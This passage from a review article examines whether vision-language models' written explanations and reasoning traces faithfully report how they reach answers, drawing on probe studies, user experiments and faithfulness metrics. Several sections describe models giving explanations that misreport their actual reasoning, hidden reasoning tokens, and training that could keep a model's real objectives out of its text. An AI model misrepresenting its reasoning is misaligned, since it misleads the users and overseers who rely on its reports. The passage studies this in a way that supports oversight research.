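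All seven smaller open models in this test ended up below nine points, although the swap had hardly affected a few of them to begin with. Zhang also corrected the first claim in the models' reasoning to match the picture. In five of six models, this raised accuracy to between 14 and 35 points above that of immediate answers.

In these models, the written relation is a cause of the answer, which an explanation written after the answer cannot be. But the text doesn't explain why the model wrote that relation. In some cases the model wrote the wrong one even though its internal states still contained the correct order, which Zhang could read out with a probe, a small classifier trained on those states. "The hexagon is on top" may show a developer what the final answer was based on, but not where the mistake came from.

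The models' answers also didn't always follow from their written reasoning. Zhang collected 3,014 cases in which a model was right when it answered immediately and wrong after reasoning. In 57% of these cases, the reasoning ended in a false statement about the picture. In another 24%, it ended in a true statement, but the model then chose the option that contradicted it.

The strongest models behaved differently. With a swapped picture and their own earlier reasoning in front of them, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon went with the new picture. Three other closed models, which Zhang ran with their reasoning mode off, followed the old text as the open models had. Claude and GPT did some further reasoning before they answered, and at least part of it was hidden from the user. In one case Claude used 196 hidden tokens. This complicates the neat division into two orders. If r is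 a hidden trace, the output of such a model can have three parts:

p(r, a, x | i, q) = p(r | i, q) · p(a | r, i, q) · p(x | a, r, i, q)

The model reasons before it answers, but a person who sees only the answer a and the explanation x gets an explanation written after the answer. That explanation could fairly summarize the reasoning r, or it could leave out the step that mattered.

### Answers that come before their reasons

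The explanation-first formula allows the text to influence the answer, but does not guarantee that it will. The factor p(a | x, i, q) may be almost the same whatever x says. This happens if the network has effectively worked out the answer from the photograph and the question before it writes anything. Its leaning toward "no" then shapes the explanation, and later comes out as the answer:

image and question → internal leaning toward "no" → explanation, then "no"

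Suppose the wording of the question "Is this a healthy meal?" makes a model lean toward "no". When asked to describe its cues before answering, the model writes that the photograph shows a hot dog with toppings and hardly any vegetables, and then answers "no". Although the description comes before the answer, the model would have said "no" without it. It might have mentioned the onions if it had leaned toward "yes".

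Training data can encourage a model to work out its answer before it writes the explanation. Liang and colleagues trained models to write in both orders, and for two of their three datasets they gave a VLM the correct answer and had it write the explanations. For the explanation-first version, they put the same text before the answer. A model trained on such examples has to predict the first words of an explanation written to fit a known answer, and working out the answer early helps it do that.

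There is some direct evidence that text-only models can form an answer before they write out their reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool for checking whether the final answer is already readable in the part of the network that processes the question. The reasoning can't affect that part, because information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones. In one example, Gemma-3-4B-it is told to think step by step about a question whose answer is Canberra. At the question mark, "Canberra" is already the top-ranked word from layer 25 of 34 onward, well before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) likewise distinguishes between when a model's preference among the possible answers stops changing and when it writes the answer, and notes that internal states and visible reasoning need not develop together.

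However, being able to read an answer from a network's internal states doesn't mean the network has decided on it. A network must prepare each word shortly before writing it, so a probe may pick up only what is about to appear. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), for example, reports a probe that did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its final answer in the conclusion, but was right 86% of the time one token before. This objection is weaker for "Canberra", which was readable before the reasoning began. But "Canberra" might have been only a first candidate, which the model could still have dropped if its reasoning had led elsewhere.

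*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The researchers replaced each text model's reasoning with a trace of similar length that the same model had written for a different question. If the model had worked out its answer internally and used the trace only as filler, this should have barely changed the probability of that answer. The probability fell in every model they tested. The researchers conclude that the words of the trace matter. This seems right, but the test is harsh, because reasoning about an unrelated problem could make a model less likely to give an answer it had already worked out.

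How much a model depends on its written reasons probably varies with the question. According to *From Perception to Integration* (2026), VLMs can make individual visual judgments without explicit reasoning, but have more trouble combining them. On questions that required this, the answer became readable from the model's internal states during the reasoning, often before the model stopped writing. Cutting the trace short at that point saved tokens and raised average accuracy on two benchmarks, so most of the answers can't have depended on the rest of the text. A question like "How many of the people wearing hats are also holding an umbrella?" may need the written steps. To answer "Is this a healthy meal?" about a photo of a hot dog, a model has to do little more than recognize the hot dog, so it can easily have its answer before it starts writing the explanation.

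## Do convincing explanations help people judge the model?

An unfaithful explanation might still be useful if it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or predict the model's behavior. Researchers were slow to test this, and for years they mostly scored explanations by how closely they resembled human ones or how well readers thought they justified the answer.

### What the early scores measured

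Some automatic scores compare a model's explanation with one that a person wrote for the same question. BLEU counts short sequences of words that the two texts share, and METEOR also accepts synonyms. BERTScore uses a language model to turn the words into lists of numbers and compares those, so it can match different words with similar meanings. All three tend to penalize a good explanation that gives a different reason from the person's. If the answer to "Is the girl happy?" is "yes", a good explanation could mention either her big smile or the goal her team has just scored. *e-ViL* uses this example to argue that human ratings are the gold standard.

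For that benchmark, each rater first answered the question, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who got it wrong. The rater then read an explanation and judged whether it justified the answer, choosing "yes" (scored as 1), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0). Three people rated each explanation, and the researchers took 300 explanations per model from each of three datasets: VQA-X, one with questions about movie scenes, and one in which the system decides whether a sentence is true of a photograph.

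| Source of the explanations | Average rating (out of 100) | Rating on VQA-X | Raters marked it as untrue to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 59.2 | 65.4 | 25.0% |
| FME | 60.1 | 63.2 | 21.8% |
| RVT | 62.8 | 67.1 | 20.4% |
| e-UG | 68.5 | 71.5 | 15.9% |
| People | 79.3 | 84.5 | – |

Raters on average preferred RVT's explanations to those of PJ-X and FME, and marked fewer of them as untrue to the image. This is surprising because RVT, a version of GPT-2, gets its only information about the image from a list of detected objects, while PJ-X and FME use much richer image features. GPT-2 had learned to write convincingly from text, which apparently made up for RVT's limited information about the image.

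The researchers also checked whether automatic scores could replace the raters. Across 3,566 explanations, BERTScore had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, at 0.293 (1 would be perfect agreement). Several scores had correlations of about 0.4 on VQA-X, but none had one above 0.138 on the movie questions.

Language models have since become much better substitutes for human raters. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) compares a model's ratings of image-classification explanations with human ratings. The correlation was at least 0.60 on six of nine criteria and 0.92 for conciseness. Developers can now cheaply estimate what readers will think of an explanation.

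But such ratings measure plausibility. Neither the ratings nor similarity to human text shows whether an explanation is faithful. Every rater would probably say "yes" to the remark about a hot dog with toppings, even if it came from the imaginary model that answers "no" regardless of the photograph.

The scoring in *e-ViL* also gives no credit for a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. The researchers calculated a model's overall score by multiplying its answer accuracy by its average explanation rating, which for e-UG on VQA-X gives 0.805 × 71.5 = 57.6. This amounts to scoring every explanation of a wrong answer as zero, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A model that answers wrongly because it mistakes onions for French fries would get no credit for mentioning the fries, even though they are the real reason for its answer.

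### Guessing whether the system was right

In 2018, Park and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge a system's performance. Participants saw a photograph, a question, the correct answer and an explanation from PJ-X, but not PJ-X's answer. They guessed whether PJ-X had answered correctly, which it had in half of the cases. They were right 57.5% of the time without explanations and 70.0% with them. When PJ-X's task was to name an activity, the figures were 51.5% and 80.5%.

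These gains are large but hard to interpret, because PJ-X writes its explanation to fit its answer, so the explanation can reveal the hidden answer. For example, a participant who knows that the correct answer to "Is this a healthy meal?" is "no" and reads "because it contains a variety of vegetables" can infer that PJ-X answered "yes" and was wrong, without learning anything about how the model works. If PJ-X had printed its answer instead of an explanation, everyone could have scored close to 100%. People who use a VQA system, by contrast, normally see its answer but don't know the correct one.

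Participants saw a heatmap as well as text, so the 70.0% also isn't the effect of text alone. With a version of the system that wrote explanations without computing a heatmap for them, participants scored 61.5% on VQA, only four points more than with no explanation. The gain was larger for activities, where they scored 76.5% with this version and 51.5% with no explanation.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested whether people could learn to predict a VQA model they nicknamed Vicki. Each of the 280 crowd workers received one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 photographs. Some had to predict whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others its exact answer. After each of the first 50 photographs, some groups learned what Vicki had done. No group received this feedback for the last 50, which served as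 the test.

Some groups also saw non-verbal explanations, either bars showing Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (without naming them) or one of two kinds of heatmap.

Feedback raised workers' accuracy at predicting Vicki's success or failure from 62.7% to about 75.8%, and at predicting its exact answers from 21.3% to 51.1%. The explanations made no statistically significant difference to either task, whether workers saw them alongside feedback, only while training, or in the test without having had any feedback.

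The study can't show that written explanations would also fail, but it found that people learned a lot by watching the model. Vicki often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed, and workers predicted its answers much better once they had seen it do this. It is fair to expect any explanation to help at least as much.

Vicki's probabilities did contain useful information about its failures. A small neural network given the probabilities for all 1,000 possible answers predicted those failures with 81% accuracy. A network given only the top five, which the bars displayed, was 61% accurate. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they also noticed that it was easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

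A later study, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), had a more favorable result. People saw an image, a question and some explanations, and predicted whether the system would be accurate. Explanations improved their predictions in cases where the system answered wrongly, so they can sometimes warn people of a failure. The value of such warnings also depends on whether people still trust the system when it is right, because someone who distrusts every answer will also catch all the wrong ones.

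### A system that receives no color

Researchers who don't know a system's weaknesses can't easily tell whether other people have understood them. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by creating a weakness themselves. They gave VQA systems grayscale versions of images, while participants saw the originals in color and didn't know about the change. If explanations reveal what a system can and can't do, participants should have noticed that it had trouble with color.

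Sieker and colleagues tested PJ-X, NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX on photographs from VQA-X and computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They included a grayscale case only if the system answered wrongly but had answered correctly in color, so that the missing color was responsible for the error. They mixed these with cases in which the system had received color. Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the system identified colors, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

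| Average ratings when the system received grayscale images | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes colors | 1.69 to 1.84 | 1.93 to 2.36 |
| Recognizes shapes | 2.08 to 2.31 | 2.53 to 2.95 |
| Overall competence | 1.60 to 1.91 | 1.88 to 2.21 |

(The ranges cover four combinations of system and dataset.)

Explanations raised every rating, including those for color, even though the systems had no color information. That increase can't have been justified, but the increase for shapes may have been, because shapes are still visible in grayscale and an explanation can mention them correctly. Ratings stayed low in both groups because participants could see that the answers were wrong.

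Participants rated color lower than shapes even without explanations, so they got some idea of the problem from the wrong answers alone. The gap between the two ratings grew for the computer-generated scenes when participants also read explanations, which is weak evidence that the explanations helped. The gap shrank slightly for the photographs.

One example shows why the explanations helped so little. Asked "What season is it?" about a grayscale photograph, NLX-GPT answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The grayscale image contained no green, but trees are usually green, and the model's training data included many explanations that mention their color. The explanation is true of the original color photograph, so a reader looking at that version has no reason to object, but it can't be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

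BERTScore did not reveal the problem either. For NLX-GPT on VQA-X, the explanations scored 0.72 with or without color in the model's input, and for PJ-X the score went from 0.71 to 0.70. Human ratings of the systems, however, were near opposite ends of the scale in the two conditions.

### Explanations make people accept more answers

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on people with relevant training doing a realistic task. The researchers asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to each examine 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system. The advice named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was correct 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases with the advice alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Participants thought they were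 using four models, but all the advice came from the same one.

Participants liked the written explanations best. They also thought the model with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text. But when the model's advice was wrong, they did worse with text alone than with a heatmap (by 6.2 points) or with both (by 7.3 points), because they agreed with the wrong advice more often.

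Three radiologists had rated separately whether the advice was correct and how much of the explanation was factually correct. A wrong diagnosis may come with accurate remarks about the X-ray, and this combination was particularly harmful. When the advice was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. So even a well-grounded explanation can mislead, because its true statements make the wrong answer more credible.

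The written explanations didn't make participants less accurate overall, because being more willing to agree helps when the advice is right. Kayser and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy among the four conditions. When accurate explanations came with correct advice and inaccurate ones with wrong advice, text and heatmaps together were the most useful, and participants did 6.3 points better than with no explanation.

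Over-reliance, or accepting a system's wrong answers, also happens with text-only models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations from these models increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. People relied less on incorrect responses when these came with sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Inconsistencies can therefore be a useful warning, which users lose if a model's writing becomes smoother without its answers becoming more accurate.

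Explanations can also mislead vision-language models that act as judges. Developers increasingly use these models to grade other models' answers, often together with explanations. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 such judges 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with a proposed answer. The judges could check each answer against the image. They rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when these had no explanation and 29.7% when an ordinary explanation followed, a drop of 12.7 points. With a reasoning trace instead of an explanation, the drop was 13.8 points.

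The judges also became less likely to reject correct answers (12.6% with an explanation, against 23.3% without). This raises the question of whether explanations made them better or worse at telling the two apart, or just more lenient. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these effects with two formulas:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Here W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, R is the share of right answers that it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the judge distinguishes better between right and wrong answers, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. With the average rates above, d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61 and c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately and similarly found a clear shift in c,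 but a change in d′ small enough to be due to chance.

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so someone who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, but the eight open models rejected fewer, with an average drop of about 20 points.

### Scoring explanations for people who can't see the image

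People who can't compare an explanation with the image find it especially hard to avoid over-relying on it. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often couldn't tell whether the photograph or the prediction was bad, and for everyday tasks they tended to blame their own camera angle or lighting. Some blind people check a description by taking another photograph or trying a second app. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) builds on this habit by showing how several models' descriptions of an image differ, since a disagreement may indicate an error.

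In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) instead had other models check the explanation and showed people the result as a score. The score combined two measures, Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness.

Visual Fidelity is the share of the explanation's visual details that a second model can confirm. GPT-4o first turns the explanation into K yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building. A vision-language model (also GPT-4o by default) then answers them by looking at the image. With aⱼ for the answer to question j, the score is

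Visual Fidelity = (number of aⱼ that are "yes") / K

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation favors the model's answer over the alternatives. GPT-4o removes every mention of the possible answers from the explanation, which leaves a masked text P. It also turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo was taken at noon". Another model estimates the probability that P entails each statement, meaning that the statement follows from P. If h₀ is the statement for the answer that the system gave, and h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on are the statements for all the options, then

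Contrastiveness = Pr(P entails h₀) / Σⱼ Pr(P entails hⱼ)

In one of their examples, the question is what time of day a photograph shows, and the options are morning, noon, afternoon and dawn. The system answers "noon", but "afternoon" is correct. Its explanation mentions a clock on the building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its highest point, but it never gives the time on the clock. Only half of the details pass the check, so Visual Fidelity is 0.50. The entailment probabilities are 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, and dawn adds next to nothing. This gives

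Contrastiveness = 0.98 / (0.01 + 0.98 + 0.72) ≈ 0.57

Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which suggests caution. The same text scored 0.88 on an existing measure of how well an explanation agrees with common sense.

He and colleagues checked whether their scores were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. On A-OKVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions that require general knowledge, the product of the two scores averaged 0.30 higher for correct answers. The common-sense score averaged only 0.03 higher, so the plausibility of an explanation was almost no help in judging whether the answer was right. On VizWiz, the dataset of blind people's questions, the product averaged only 0.06 higher for correct answers. One reason for the smaller difference is that the dataset counts some good answers as wrong. An expert checked 20 GPT-4o answers that had been marked wrong despite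 high Visual Fidelity and found that 12 were valid.

For their main user study, He and colleagues chose 100 A-OKVQA questions, half of which a small model called LLaVA-v1.5-7B had answered correctly. Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation but not the image. They judged the answer correct or incorrect, or chose "unsure". Each version of the study had 30 participants, who each judged ten answers.

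| What participants saw | Accuracy of definite judgments | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Explanation and a random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Explanation and the product of the two scores | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The product raised accuracy by 11.1 points and reduced false belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. The random score also cut false belief by ten points, probably because seeing a score, sometimes a low one, made people more cautious. But they also rejected more right answers, and their accuracy hardly changed. The real score improved their judgments of both right and wrong answers, so they were evidently using the information in it.

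In a separate study, participants judged each A-OKVQA answer before and after reading the explanation. With the answer alone, they were unsure in 63% to 86% of cases, depending on the group. The explanation reduced this to between 17% and 38%. But the accuracy of their definite judgments rose in only four of the seven groups and fell in the other three, with final accuracy between 55% and 64%. The explanations reduced doubt much more than they helped people judge correctly. These comparisons are rough, because the questions people felt able to judge before reading the explanation were probably the easier ones.

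A score like this helps people decide whether to believe an answer. A blind user could learn from it that the date on a milk carton needs another check, though He and colleagues say the method still needs extensive testing with blind and low-vision people. The score can be wrong because it depends on other models. Experts checked the verifying model's answers to 210 verification questions and found that 95.0% were correct.

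But the score does not measure faithfulness, because neither of its formulas includes how the model produced the answer. Visual Fidelity compares the explanation with the image, so it tests whether the explanation is grounded, while Contrastiveness compares the explanation with the possible answers. A faithful explanation that attributed the answer to the question's wording would mention no visual details, so K would be zero and Visual Fidelity would be undefined.

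He and colleagues mostly had the models answer first, then explain in response to a second prompt that included the answer. They write that this separation ensures the explanation "truly reflects the model's own line of thought". This doesn't follow, since a model can write fitting reasons for answers it didn't give, as NLX-GPT does.

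## What would a faithful explanation of a visual answer require?

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility and argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, researchers can't write the correct explanations in advance and mark a model against them, as they do with answers.

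Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness because they think it is unproductive to ask whether an explanation method is simply faithful or not. An explanation approximates what the model does, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input for which it fails. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" for this reason. A method could be faithful enough to use with one model or task but not another, or only for certain kinds of input.

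That still leaves open what to measure. For a visual answer, an ideal explanation would meet six requirements:

- The features it cites are in the image.
- The model registered those features.
- They made a difference to the answer.
- The explanation leaves out no decisive influence, such as the wording of the question.
- It separates what came from the image from what came from general knowledge.
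- It lets a reader predict the model's answers when the image or question changes.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a similar standard for reasoning traces. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them rather than on a hidden factor, and no critical cause may be missing. They also prefer correct reasoning, but are less strict about it because an explanation of bad reasoning can still be faithful.

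### Features that are there, and that the model registered

Measures designed for text-only explanations can't check the first requirement. He and colleagues point out that these measures rate qualities like informativeness and common sense without using the image. The explanation "because there are waves" would get the same score whether the photograph showed waves or a flat sea.

An explanation can fail this requirement and still be faithful, like the one that cited French fries because the model had mistaken onions for them. Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The explanation "There is a sign ahead" would lead engineers to the classifier, whereas "No obstacles ahead" would misreport the error and send them looking for the wrong fault.

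A false statement about an image can come from misperceiving the image or from misreporting the reasoning, and these errors need different fixes. Telling them apart requires knowing what the model encoded about the image. Probes can sometimes show this, although a model may encode a feature without using it. Zhang, for example, found the correct order of two shapes in the internal states of models that wrote the wrong order.

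### Features that made a difference

A hypothetical toy model answers "Is the water calm?" by adding up points for rough water. It answers "no" if the total exceeds 1 and "yes" otherwise. Given a photograph of a sea with waves and foam, it answers "no, because there are waves". The table shows three ways the model might have reached this answer.

| Version of the toy model | Wording | Waves | Foam | Everything present | Waves removed | Only waves present |
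|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording decides | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.7: "no" | 1.2: "no" | 0.5: "yes" |
| Waves or foam suffice | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2: "no" | 1.1: "no" | 1.1: "no" |
| Waves and foam both needed | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2: "no" | 0.6: "yes" | 0.6: "yes" |

A piece of evidence is necessary for an answer if removing it changes the answer. It is sufficient if it produces the answer on its own.

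When the question's wording determines the answer, the waves are neither necessary nor sufficient. The explanation is grounded, and the model did detect the waves, but it would also have answered "no" for a photograph of a pond. When either waves or foam would be enough to produce the answer, the evidence is redundant. Removing only the waves or only the foam leaves the answer unchanged, so someone who tested the two features one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they account for the whole score.

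So an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a cited feature was irrelevant. Keeping only the waves, or removing the waves and foam together, distinguishes the two cases. When both features are needed, neither is sufficient alone, so "because there are waves" is true but incomplete.

Real models produce probabilities, which allow a graded version of these tests. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, describes two measures that researchers had developed for highlighted words in a text:

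comprehensiveness = p(a | whole input) − p(a | input without the cited evidence)

sufficiency = p(a | whole input) − p(a | cited evidence only)

Here, a is the model's answer. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the evidence. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be close to zero, because the evidence alone should keep the model about as confident as before. If the waves are redundant, both values are low.

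Ambsdorf adapted these measures to written explanations of visual answers and added a third, which compares the inputs relevant to the answer with those relevant to the explanation. The new measure didn't necessarily agree with the other two. An explanation can do well on one requirement and badly on another, so a single faithfulness score may hide the failure that matters to a particular reader.

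The toy model also simplifies by adding up separate points, whereas in a real network the word "calm" and the waves might affect the answer only in combination. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a similar problem in fact-checking, where a name supports a verdict because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Scores for individual words can't represent that connection, so a written explanation that describes it accurately has an advantage over them.

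For photographs, researchers must also decide whether a "necessary" feature is one the model needs or one the scene needs to support the answer. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, use the second definition, so a feature is necessary if the picture no longer supports the answer once it is removed. In their example, a model recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield. After someone edits out the headlights, "car" is still a good answer. The model's new explanation may mention that the headlights are missing, but it fails the test if it still cites them as evidence.

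This is a fair way to treat redundant evidence, but it can let a bad explanation pass. Suppose the wording decides the toy model's answer, and someone removes the waves from the photograph. The model still answers "no" and now writes "because there is foam". The foam is there and supports the answer, so the output is consistent with the edited picture, even though the model gave the foam no points. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limit, treating a failed test as evidence of a faithfulness gap but a passed test only as a sign that this edit revealed no inconsistency.

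### Influences that the explanation leaves out

An explanation of a visual answer is especially likely to omit the question's wording. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, measured how much four small open VLMs relied on text and on the image. They used Shapley values, which estimate how much each word or image patch changes the probability of the output, averaged over many combinations of the other inputs. With Φ_T for the total size of the text's contributions and Φ_I for the image's,

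text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

On VQA questions, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the contributions to the answer. This doesn't mean the models mostly guessed, because any model has to read the question to know what to look for. When the models wrote explanations, the text share fell by 1 to 30 points across the tasks, so the image mattered more for explaining than for answering. A reader of these explanations could easily overestimate how much the image mattered to the answer.

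Researchers disagree about whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include all critical causes, though not every computation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that many tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They argue that describing a network's computation in a few sentences always requires leaving something out, so a missing factor doesn't make the rest false.

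Zaman and Srivastava examined a common test for text models, in which researchers add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". A reasoning trace fails if the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces failed. But when Zaman and Srivastava generated many traces for each question, Gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts for almost 90% of the questions. They conclude that many single traces had left out something the model could have reported. Generating more traces barely helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, and two other models stayed below 50% even with the professor hint.

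They also found that a hint can affect an answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. In visual question answering, the wording of a question might lead a model to search for signs of rough water, detect waves and answer "no" because of them. The explanation "because there are waves" would describe a real step in this process but omit the influence of the wording.

This is a good reason not to call every omission a falsehood, but it doesn't help much in practice, because a user normally sees only one explanation, and the missing influence might have appeared in one of fifteen others. Part of the disagreement is over what "because" means. If it means "this contributed", the explanation about waves is true in all three versions of the toy model. If it means "without this, the answer would have been different", the explanation is true only when waves and foam are both needed. Readers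 who want to know what the model will do next probably understand "because" in the second way. For them, an omission matters if it would lead them to expect the wrong answer on another photograph.

### What the model saw and what it already knew

Most visual answers combine evidence from the image with general knowledge. Suppose the toy model's photograph shows surfers on a sea too blurred for waves to be visible. A more capable model might infer from the surfers that there are waves, and answer "no". The explanation "because there are people surfing, and surfing needs waves" would report this reasoning correctly, while "because there are waves" would present an inference as an observation. There may well have been waves, so the second explanation could be grounded and still misreport the model's reasoning.

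The difference affects which mistakes a reader should expect. A model that infers waves from surfers will make mistakes when people are sitting on surfboards in a flat bay, while one that detects waves may make mistakes when the light is poor. Sieker and colleagues found the same confusion in a system that cited green trees to explain its answer, although it had received a grayscale photograph.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) proposes two checks on the visual evidence in a reasoning trace. For relevance, GPT-4o judges whether the evidence supports the model's answer. For sufficiency, GPT-4o answers the question from that evidence alone, and the researchers compare its answer with the correct one. These checks can reveal traces with too little visual evidence. But GPT-4o may supply knowledge that the trace should have stated, such as that surfing needs waves. And since GPT-4o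 receives only the evidence, a correct answer doesn't show that the original model used that evidence.

### Predicting the next answer

An explanation that meets the other requirements should also help people predict what the model will do. Simulatability measures this. An observer sees an input, the model's answer and an altered input, and predicts the model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, then

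gain = A₁ − A₀

normalized gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The baseline matters because observers can often guess the new answers well from the original answer alone. If they predict 60% correctly without explanations and 70% with them, the gain is 10 points. The normalized gain is 25%, because the explanations eliminated a quarter of the mistakes.

In the toy model where the question's wording decides the answer, the explanation "because there are waves" would lead observers to wrongly predict "yes" for a photograph of flat water. "Because of how you worded the question" would lead them to correctly predict "no".

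Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 text models. In one task, a model read a patient's details and decided whether the patient had heart disease. The altered inputs came from real records that differed in at most two features, such as age. Five other models acted as observers. Explanations helped for every model. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalized gain from 11% to 36.5%.

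This is some of the best evidence that models' explanations contain information about their behavior, though it comes from text models. When Mayne and colleagues had other models explain the same answers, those explanations helped less, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. But between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations were highly misleading: all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In some of these cases, the model broke a rule it had just stated.

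In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that the size of the gain also depends on the observer and on how the questions are altered. They changed yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" in several ways, and explanations helped both people and models predict the new answers. A weaker model gained about 31 points on average and a stronger one about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without explanations.

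An explanation may also help an observer predict a model's answers because it contains information about the task, regardless of what it reveals about the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth gave an observer model step-by-step reasoning about questions on a short text. Reasoning by a Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the gain did not require information specific to Llama. To measure what a model's explanations reveal about that model, researchers need to compare them with other models' explanations, as Mayne and colleagues did.

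The choice of altered images would matter just as much in VQA. Waves and foam usually occur together, so "because there are waves" would predict a model's answers well on ordinary photographs even if the model responded only to foam. Only images with waves but no foam, or foam but no waves, would reveal the error. Such images are rarer, and a photograph edited to create one may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Changes can also be too large. Mayne and colleagues cite a text example in which a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. A follow-up question about whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests whether the observer knows what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

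Another complication is that the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. A wrong prediction may then be due to chance, so tests should compare how often each answer occurs over several runs.

### Does a network have a reason at all?

All these requirements assume that the answer has a reason that an explanation can report. But a network computes many things in parallel, and a sentence has to describe them one at a time. Barez and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Networks can also have backup routes that take over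 when researchers block the main one. A skeptic might conclude that "the reason" is a fiction and that only a full list of the calculations would be a true explanation.

Barez and colleagues reply that a faithful explanation can be a correct causal abstraction, a simplified account of the causes that still gives the right result when someone intervenes on them. "The website rejected the password because it was too short" is a true explanation because a longer password would have worked, even though the computer worked with voltages and has no component for shortness. Similarly, "waves or foam would have been enough" is true of one version of the toy model, so redundancy makes the true explanation longer but not impossible.

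This also gives readers some choice in the level of description. A user can ask about waves and an engineer about groups of neurons, and both can get true answers. The reply is weaker when a model relies on something people have no word for, such as a texture that some waves share with some carpets. Any short description of it will be wrong for some images, so even the best available explanation will be only partly faithful.

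Another objection is that people often misreport their own reasons too, so the standard may be unfairly high. Barez and colleagues answer that people's accounts can be checked against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its text, and that researchers may inspect a model's internal states in ways they may not inspect a person's. The standard also matters because other research already depends on reasoning traces meeting it. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on these traces and estimated that 21.7% built methods or safety arguments that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. Among papers on medical AI, the estimate was 14 of 35.

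### Faithfulness or just a consistent story?

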